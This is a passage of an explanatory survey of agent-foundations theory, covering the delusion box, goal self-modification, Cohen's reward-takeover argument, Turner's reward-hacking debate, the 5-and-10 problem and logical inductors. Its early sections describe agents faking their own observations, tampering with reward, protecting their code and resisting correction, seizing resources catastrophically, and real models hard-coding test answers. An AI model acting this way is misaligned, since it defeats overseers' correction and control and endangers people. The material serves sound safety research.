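- A prediction-seeking agent gains utility by correctly predicting its next input, so it makes the box output something easy to predict.
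- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. Faked observations tell it nothing about the world behind the box, so it does not keep using it.

The reward-seeker leaves the box alone only while it doubts that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and r the average reward per cycle without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r is 0.9.

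Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as informal arguments. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists, but AIXI with a bad prior might never explore that much. The utility of all three agents that cheat also depends only on what they observe. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility over the agent's model of the world. Such an agent gains nothing from a faked observation if its model distinguishes fake observations from real ones. Maximizing utility therefore doesn't by itself lead an agent to use the delusion box.

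### Why the reward-seeker guards its code

In a second version of the model, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case with only one possible replacement, a "simpleton" program that repeats the same action forever and makes the box report a reward of 0. The original agent makes the box report 1, so it gets the full reward exactly when its code is intact. An agent whose only goal is to keep its original code has the same utility function, 1 when the code is intact and 0 otherwise, so the two agents behave identically if both know their environment.

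The prediction-seeker also tries to protect its code, but unlike the reward-seeker, it has to replace all its inputs, not just the reward, so it can't see threats coming. The knowledge-seeker protects its code too, because it couldn't choose informative experiments if it became a simpleton, but survival alone gives it no new knowledge.

Whether the reward-seeker tries to survive depends on the number the simpleton reports. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the original agent would expect the maximum reward whether or not it survived, so it would have no reason to protect itself. The theorems about AIXI's death likewise depended on the reward assigned to death. Without assuming a particular value for these rewards, one can still conclude that an agent that has secured the maximum reward will resist anything it expects to lower that reward.

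### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can change their goals. In each cycle the agent chooses both an action and the utility function its next version will have. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

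Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on how it calculates value:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores them with its present utility function. It also assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to its code.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function too, but it predicts what its modified version would actually do.

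Suppose the agent plays one game per cycle and gets a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Each cycle counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so a steady utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. The agent wins 80 percent of its games when it tries. After the change, it has no reason to try and wins 30 percent. It still tries to win the current game, because the change affects its play only from the next game on.

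| Value function | Never changes its goal | Changes its goal now | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | None |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent gives every game a score of 1 after the change, including the current one. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 80 percent of the time. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for the current game and 2.7 for all later ones combined, for a total of 3.5. Any of the three would actually achieve that total, by the original standard, if it made the change.

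Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, which fits AIXI.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent will do this only if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof works forward one cycle at a time. Choosing the next version is part of the current action, and the agent gives every percept some chance of occurring. A version that would respond badly to even one percept therefore has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent doesn't choose it.

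Hibbard had already shown that an agent will not modify its utility function, but he allowed it to modify itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement would hold for ignorant agents too. An ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its code and wrecking it, so it is safe only because of that rule for ties, and its good behaviour fails the encoding test. The realistic agent passes because the only changes that tie with keeping its code are harmless.

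The theorem also assumes that the agent's modifications don't affect its percepts, and this assumption matters more. In Soares's game from the previous section, a realistic Rob would rewrite its code to include the commitment that Omega looks for, even though the new code gives away something the old code would have kept. Goal preservation can therefore fail when others can read the agent's code and respond to it.

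Designers might not want a realistic agent anyway. If they misspecify its utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. It may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores, because exploring usually reduces expected utility.

### Taking control of the reward

The realistic chess agent keeps its utility function but might still alter the chess program to report wins. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced agents would do something similar in the real world.

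Cohen explains their main example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The result will refute the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent has a reason to control the camera.

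The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Its prior doesn't favour the distal hypothesis overwhelmingly.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
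6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares this to playing Go against AlphaGo.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a 1 percent chance, and the test forfeits one cycle's reward. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent can write "1" on the paper and gain 0.4 in every later cycle. With 1,000 cycles left, the test has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, well above the 0.6 forfeited. With 5 cycles left, the expected gain is only 0.02, so an agent that looks just a few cycles ahead would not run the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as one of several safeguards.

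The third assumption again depends on the choice of universal machine. If the proximal hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe, its probability is about one in a billion and the agent never runs the test. Cohen accepts that this assumption can fail. For an agent that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers can represent the proximal hypothesis with few extra bits.

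Cohen expects the outcome to be catastrophic because the agent could always make its control slightly more secure. It would have reason to use any resources that people fail to defend, even if doing so only raised the probability of permanent maximum reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would be left without the energy to grow food. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen gives estimates that he describes as deliberately optimistic. Even so, he allows only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without special care to avoid the paper's assumptions would violate at least one of them.

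### Does training produce reward maximizers?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition. The AI researcher Alex Turner accepts that it would seize control of its reward, but denies that this matters for real systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do not approach AIXI as they improve.

The argument starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, each action changes the parameters θ of a neural network by

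Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action the network just took. The network does not need to represent or predict the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button itself in each episode. Over 100,000 episodes of training, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never presses the button, in which case training never directly reinforces pressing it. AIXI would press the button without having tried it before, as soon as its model predicted enough reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner objects that they require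 far more exploration than any real system could survive.

Turner adds that a robot that has come to care about tidying would refuse to press the button, because the reward would change what it cares about. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way, so this part of Turner's argument depends on the same premises about foresight and present goals. Turner is using ideas from the theory of ideal agents to explain why real agents will not behave like AIXI.

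Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately seeking reward. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. An agent that learned this strategy would try it elsewhere. One reader objected that a player who wants to win doesn't want points from cheating. Another compared the agent to a monk who refuses narcotics despite knowing they would feel intensely rewarding. Cohen answered that an agent's deeper motives don't matter if it is in fact trying to maximize its reward.

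In the video games, an agent that wants to win and one that wants reward behave the same way until cheating becomes possible, so the games don't show which goal an agent has. Similarly, the distal and proximal hypotheses fit the same data, and the agent has a reason to test one hypothesis against the other only if it already cares about the reward itself.

Other critics object that Turner's argument covers too few systems. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. But many systems plan with a model and choose actions by their predicted reward. The critics add that even a method without a model could train a network that learns to plan for reward internally.

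### Evidence from trained models

In December 2025 Turner pointed out that people use the term "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, often cut corners on programming tasks, and models of that period sometimes wrote the expected test answers into a program instead of making it work. Copying the test answers is specification gaming, so it does not prove Turner wrong.

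That distinction weakens the evidence against Turner, but the cheating is still relevant to Cohen's argument. These models already pursue passing tests, which is closer to the reward signal than the working program their designers intended. The evidence doesn't show whether more capable models would pursue the signal itself.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Anthropic, 2024) tested tampering directly by training a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then giving it a chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in fewer than 1 in 500 trials. An agent that maximized reward and understood the situation would have done so almost every time, so the model was not such an agent. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because the model is more than two years old and may often have failed to notice the opportunity.

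A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be pursuing reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what its training data contained about AI.

Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. The original essay argued that an agent would form other goals before it had any concept of reward. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Their training text also includes many descriptions of AI systems that seek reward, and the models may imitate those systems.

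Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer, and has said what would prove this wrong. Given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward, a trained model would have to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and do both without having been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so.

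## Proof-based agents that reject the better action

An agent that can predict its own choices may have trouble evaluating the options it will not choose, even if it knows everything about its world. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it can work out in advance that it will take the $5, it still needs a way to assess what would happen if it took the $10. This is the *5-and-10 problem*. Some agents that act on proofs take the $5 because they have proved that taking the $10 would get them nothing.

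In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the world is a program U that outputs 10 if the agent program A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. The agent spends a long but limited time searching for PA proofs of sentences of the form

"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. One would expect the search to fail, since the $5 bill isn't worth more than the $10 bill.

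It succeeds because, in classical logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it outputs 5.
2. U then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of P is also true, because its condition is false.
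4. PA can carry out this reasoning by examining the two programs, so PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Because the search has a time limit, a fully rigorous version needs the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

PA proves both P and the sentence "if A = 10 then U = 10", and both are true. The second half of P is a *spurious counterfactual*, a provable but misleading statement about an action, true only because the agent does not take that action. Searching for longer doesn't help the agent, because a long search guarantees that it finds the proof.

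One could avoid the problem by substituting each possible action into the world program and running it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, acknowledges that a similar method would give correct answers in simple worlds. But these agents are meant to implement *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent asks what follows if its own algorithm produces a certain output. An agent that answers this by deduction can recognize copies of itself without being told where they are. If its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma runs an equivalent program, a proof about the agent's output can also apply to the opponent's.

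### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent treats the two bills differently. It takes the $10 by default, and only a proof in favour of the $5 can change that. An agent that treated the bills alike would look for any proof about the two payoffs and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because there is a short proof from U's code that each bill pays its face value.

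But a spurious proof can be short too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev (2012) considers adding a long computation to the part of the world program that returns the higher payoff. This makes the non-spurious proof longer, but the spurious proof need not involve that part of the program, so it stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one first. If the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

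Slepnev's main example separates the agent from the program that supplies its proofs. The agent checks each proof it receives and takes any action that a valid proof shows to be best. Action 1 gives a utility of 5, and any other action gives 10. The supplier searches for a proof of the sentence X, "if A = 1 then U = 5, and if A ≠ 1 then U is at most 5", where A is the agent's action and U is its utility. If X has a proof, the supplier finds it, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10, and checking the proof doesn't prevent this because the proof is valid.

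*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the usual argument confuses the existence of a proof with the agent finding it. If the agent acts on the first relevant proof it finds, it might find a proof in favour of the $10 before it finds a proof of P, so the existence of a proof of P would not guarantee that it takes the $5. If the agent instead searches only for a proof of P, the argument works, but the agent's failure is unsurprising because its designer has made it impossible for it to take the $10.

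Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a little less contrived than that, since it accepts any proof that favours the $5 and takes the $10 if it finds none. But the objection is right that the argument needs more than the existence of a proof. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about the steps from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it". If those steps were always valid, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

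Benson-Tilsen also analyzes an agent that treats every action alike and knows its own search order. This agent has a halting oracle, which tells it whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves would follow from that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

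Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then PA proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes the $10, it gets x", so the agent records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5 and therefore doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

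Benson-Tilsen's theorem determines the agent's choice for any search order. Applied to this problem, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, it gives the following results:

| First payoff checked for the $10 bill | $5 bill: 0 first | $5 bill: 5 first | $5 bill: 10 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends on the tie rule | Takes $5 | Takes $5 |
| 5 | Takes $10 | Depends on the tie rule | Depends on the tie rule |
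| 10 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |

A programmer might well have the agent count upwards from 0 for both bills. The agent then takes whichever bill the tie rule favours, even though the bills differ in value. The prediction that the agent takes the $5 therefore fails the encoding test, because it depends on the search order and the tie rule.

If the designer doesn't know the payoffs in advance, the agent is guaranteed to choose the best action only if it starts its search by checking the highest possible payoff for every action.

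### The chicken rule

An earlier solution adds an instruction to the agent's code. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) presents an agent based on ideas developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first asks the oracle whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. This instruction is called the *chicken rule*, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the rule doesn't apply, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

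In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves from U's code that taking the $10 pays 10. Suppose PA also proved that taking the $10 pays 0. Together, these imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA would prove that too. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. If everything PA proves is true, the spurious proof can't exist. The agent takes the $10 even though it can't rule out the spurious proof within PA, because PA can't prove its own soundness.

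Slepnev used an oracle because earlier agents searched only for proofs up to a certain length, and the world program didn't determine that length. But the chicken rule also works without an oracle. Suppose an agent first searches for proofs of up to 3,000 symbols that it will not take some action, then for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols about payoffs. If there were both an honest and a spurious proof about the $10, each under 1,000 symbols, they could be joined into a proof that the agent won't take the $10. Joining them adds few symbols, so the agent would have found the combined proof in its first search and taken the $10, making PA inconsistent. The result passes the limit test if the search is long enough to find the honest proofs.

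The agent must also be able to tell which payoff is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* notes that Slepnev's algorithm works when payoffs are whole numbers or fractions but not when they are arbitrary real numbers, because even an oracle of this kind can't always compare those.

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The rule leads to a bad choice in the Troll Bridge problem, discussed later.

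### Provability logic

Researchers later reformulated these agents in *provability logic*, which treats "PA proves" as an operator □ and ignores the internal structure of the sentences it applies to. In this logic, Löb's theorem becomes the principle □(□A → A) → □A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this principle first appeared in 1963, in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic.

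Provability logic makes it possible to write an agent and its world as equations and solve them. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) gives an example that amounts to the 5-and-10 problem. The agent takes the $10 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes the $5. Let T mean "the agent takes the $10" and W mean "the world pays 10". The two programs give

T ↔ □(T → W)
W ↔ T

Substituting T for W in the first line gives T ↔ □(T → T). PA proves T → T, so T is true and the agent, which has no chicken rule in its code, takes the $10.

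Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a general version of this agent. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that PA proves will lead to each one, and takes the first such action it finds.

To see why this works, suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome, since a false condition implies anything. So the agent's search ends while it is still checking the best outcome. The agent can't choose a, because PA would then have proved something false, so it must choose another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Spurious counterfactuals can still exist, but they are harmless. In the example above, PA proves that the agent takes the $10, so it also proves that taking the $5 would pay 10. The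 agent doesn't need that sentence because it has already found a way to get 10.

This agent needs no explicit chicken rule because its search order has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen's result requires the agent to check the best outcome first. Any action that PA rules out then appears to have the highest possible payoff, so the agent has no reason to reject it in favour of something worse. Unlike the explicit rule, this method requires a best possible outcome to start from.

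### Proof length as a guide to counterfactuals

These designs stop spurious counterfactuals from causing bad choices, but they don't explain what makes a counterfactual spurious. One natural idea is that a genuine counterfactual usually has a shorter proof than a spurious one. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if X then Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if X then not Y", then Y would really happen if X were true.

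Proof length depends on the formal system, much as program length depends on the universal machine. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 essay, a participant warned that someone could adjust the system to make chosen proofs longer and lead the agent into a Löbian trap. Sam Eisenstat showed in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* that the conjecture fails even in ordinary PA.

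In this example, action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, it seems obvious that action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA can prove that it would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. Then PA must be consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds, so PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10".
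3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that A = 1, and therefore that U = 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

PA therefore proves "if A = 1 then U = 0". It doesn't prove "if A = 1 then U = 10", because then the agent would take action 1 and lines 3 to 5 would show that PA is inconsistent. According to the conjecture, if the agent took action 1, U really would be 0 and PA really would be inconsistent.

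Eisenstat traces the error to line 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. The deduction is valid, but when we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we normally change the effects of the action and leave its causes alone. The problem can also arise when PA proves both the misleading statement and the honest one, if the agent only checks proofs up to length n. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to log n, while the honest proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

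*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding the consistency of PA to the assumptions. With this assumption, Eisenstat's example has a short proof that action 1 yields 10, which only requires reading the world program. The proof that it yields 0 still has to go through Gödel's theorem and is longer. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless built counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, which required a more general notion of a probability distribution.

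### What remains after fixing the search order

In the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, someone defended the puzzle by arguing that its core is not specific to any formalization. An agent that takes the $10 may still consider a world in which it takes the $5, and it needs some account of how that could have happened. The defender agreed that the failure is not inevitable, and that often one can expose it only by changing the algorithm, deliberately breaking it to learn something.

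Soares and Fallenstein give an example that supports this defence. They use the best-first search to evaluate a different program, which always outputs Low. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that Med would yield 3. If the search considers Med before High, it reports Med as the best action. The search order protects an agent's own decisions because a false claim about them would change what the agent does, but it doesn't help here because the other program outputs Low whatever the search finds.

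So the agent chooses the $5 only because it finds a particular proof first. But if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves, for every possible payoff, that taking the action implies that payoff. The agent then can't use classical implication to evaluate the action, whatever order it searches in. People seem to reason about impossible conditions without this difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and this description would still seem right if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

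Whether this matters for real agents depends on how well they can predict themselves. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, by the philosopher Alexander Kocurek, argues that a close relative of UDT usually doesn't require reasoning about mathematical impossibilities, although it seems to. An agent that is unsure which algorithm it uses can ask what would happen if its algorithm, whatever it is, recommended the $10. This is a possible scenario, since the agent might have used a different algorithm. The problem arises only if the agent is certain that it runs a particular function and has to imagine that function giving an output it doesn't give. People are rarely in this position, but an artificial agent that can read its source code might be.

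An agent that can read its own code may still be unable to work out what that code will do. The 5-and-10 problem is troubling because Löb's theorem can give the agent a proof about its own choice without the agent simulating itself.

Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show that we lack a theory of something people do easily, not because they expect intelligent machines to get it wrong. Someone who is sure to take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This odd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option, but a formal agent can hold an equally odd belief about the better option and reject that option because of it. Some uncertainty doesn't necessarily help, since an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still reason this way about the case where it does. An agent that uses probabilities also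 has to divide by zero if it conditions on an action it is certain not to take.

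## Logical inductors and the value of untaken actions

The agents in the previous section know only what they can prove about their options. An agent could instead estimate each action's outcome, using probabilities for mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide such probabilities because it treats the result of a known calculation as certain, as in the example of the ball in the box.

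In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. Levine still presents it as one answer to the problem.

### Prices and traders

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. Every day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *deductive process* gradually outputs theorems. By day n it might have output every theorem with a PA proof of at most n symbols.

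A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at that day's prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. A trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of these possible values, across all days, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

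For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose money only until the sentence is proved, and after that it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a theorem implies that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

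Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that computes such prices. It lists all efficient traders, gives each one a weight and a budget, and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond continuously to prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at any price, but it isn't allowed because it jumps from buying to selling. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

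A logical inductor's prices can be accurate long before any proof appears. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. For large n, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that the program gives one of these outputs on input n, even if running it would take millions of years. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to "the nth digit is a 7".

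### Guarantees without a timetable

These results describe what eventually happens, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long it takes for every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if it were a theorem. Two searches run side by side could then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a day on which the price is too low for a theorem. If the sentence is not a theorem, the second search always succeeds, because the price settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can calculate these days for every sentence and margin.

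This rules out a single timetable for all sentences, but other bounds are possible. Bounding each trader's total gains, based on its starting wealth, limits the total size of the market's mistakes but not when they occur. Defenders of logical induction add that many useful results in learning theory are asymptotic too. Still, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

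How fast the inductor learns also depends on the order in which its designer lists the traders. In the published construction, the 40th trader does nothing before day 40, and its weight includes a factor of 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. Any order produces a logical inductor, so the asymptotic guarantees pass the encoding test, but the prices on a particular day fail it because they depend on the order.

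Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, derives similar guarantees for a version of AIXI's predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies this rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities for the odd ones. The oracle lets the predictor consider this hypothesis, which limits how much worse the predictor can do than the hypothesis. If describing the rule takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability above 0.9 all but at most 131 times.

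Learning part of a pattern therefore passes the second-setting test. Kusum's bound is more explicit than anything in the original theory of logical induction, but it requires an oracle, and it limits how many errors occur, not when the last one can occur.

### Why the limit fails the criterion

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability. However, a market that used these limiting prices every day would not be a logical inductor.

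To see why, take an infinite string of bits that the axioms leave completely undetermined. The prices of the 1,024 possibilities for its first 10 bits sum to $1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. Consider a trader that works through a list of the possible opening strings of every length. Each day it sells what it holds and puts $1 into the next string on the list. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. But when it reaches the cheap 10-bit string, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, each worth $1 if that string is correct. Longer strings offer larger possible gains, and no theorem ever rules them out, so the trader exploits the market.

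A real logical inductor avoids this because its prices can still move against the trader. The result is puzzling because the trader never makes any money. It counts as exploiting the market only because the definition includes gains in any world that the theorems haven't ruled out, however improbable.

Researchers have suggested two weaker definitions of exploitation. One counts unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other requires the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity in some world, whereas the trader above is usually down by $1 and only occasionally holds something valuable.

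The second proposal probably doesn't help. A trader could look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, … such that, for every n, the first n are all true with probability at most 2^(−n), and spend 2^(−n) dollars on shares of their conjunction. It would spend at most $1 in total and own at least one share of each conjunction. If all the sentences were true, its wealth would grow without bound.

A weaker criterion that accepts the limiting prices may make little practical difference. One of the researchers involved described, from memory, an unpublished result that any procedure satisfying such a criterion for every possible deductive process also satisfies the original one. If that is right, the limit fails only because the market is judged against a single deductive process, and this would not be a reason to doubt procedures that learn from any source of theorems.

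### A bet that nothing settles

These guarantees all concern sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, or patterns that the reasoner later observes. An agent choosing between actions also needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee for such questions. A logical inductor's probability for any sentence that PA refutes goes to zero, and nothing ensures that probabilities conditional on that sentence are reasonable.

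*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) returns to the 5-and-10 problem to show how this affects decisions. Each day an agent takes $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount divided by 10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each action. It takes the $5 if the estimate for that action is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. It trades in conditional contracts, which pay out only if the agent takes a particular action and are void otherwise.

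1. The trader bets that taking the $5 would give a utility of 0.5 and that taking the $10 would give about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these estimates.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The bets about the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on those either.
5. The trader still has its wealth the next day and makes the same bets again.

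In the limit, this agent always takes the $5, so it never corrects its wrong estimate of what taking the $10 would bring, just as AIXI with the dogmatic prior never learns what disobedience would bring. Unlike the proof-based version, this failure involves no false implication.

Garrabrant proves only that such an inductor exists. An equally rich trader could bet that the $10 is worth 1, and it would also lose nothing as long as the agent kept taking the $5. The outcome therefore depends on how much money each side starts with, which the construction sets arbitrarily. The prediction that the agent takes the $5 fails the encoding test. A weaker conclusion passes: the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that such an agent will learn to take the $10.

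The commenter William_S asked whether the wealthy trader was representative of the problem. He suggested adding other traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, so that the first trader would lose its wealth. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, however high the market probability of that action. He defended the example by saying that logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

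In a separate comment, Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, observed that agents with a halting oracle can solve the problem even without a chicken rule. He concluded that the difficulty was "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated". Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability logic fix this example. The agent can prove that taking the $10 gives a utility of 1, and an inductor that always respected proved statements would not accept the trader's bet.

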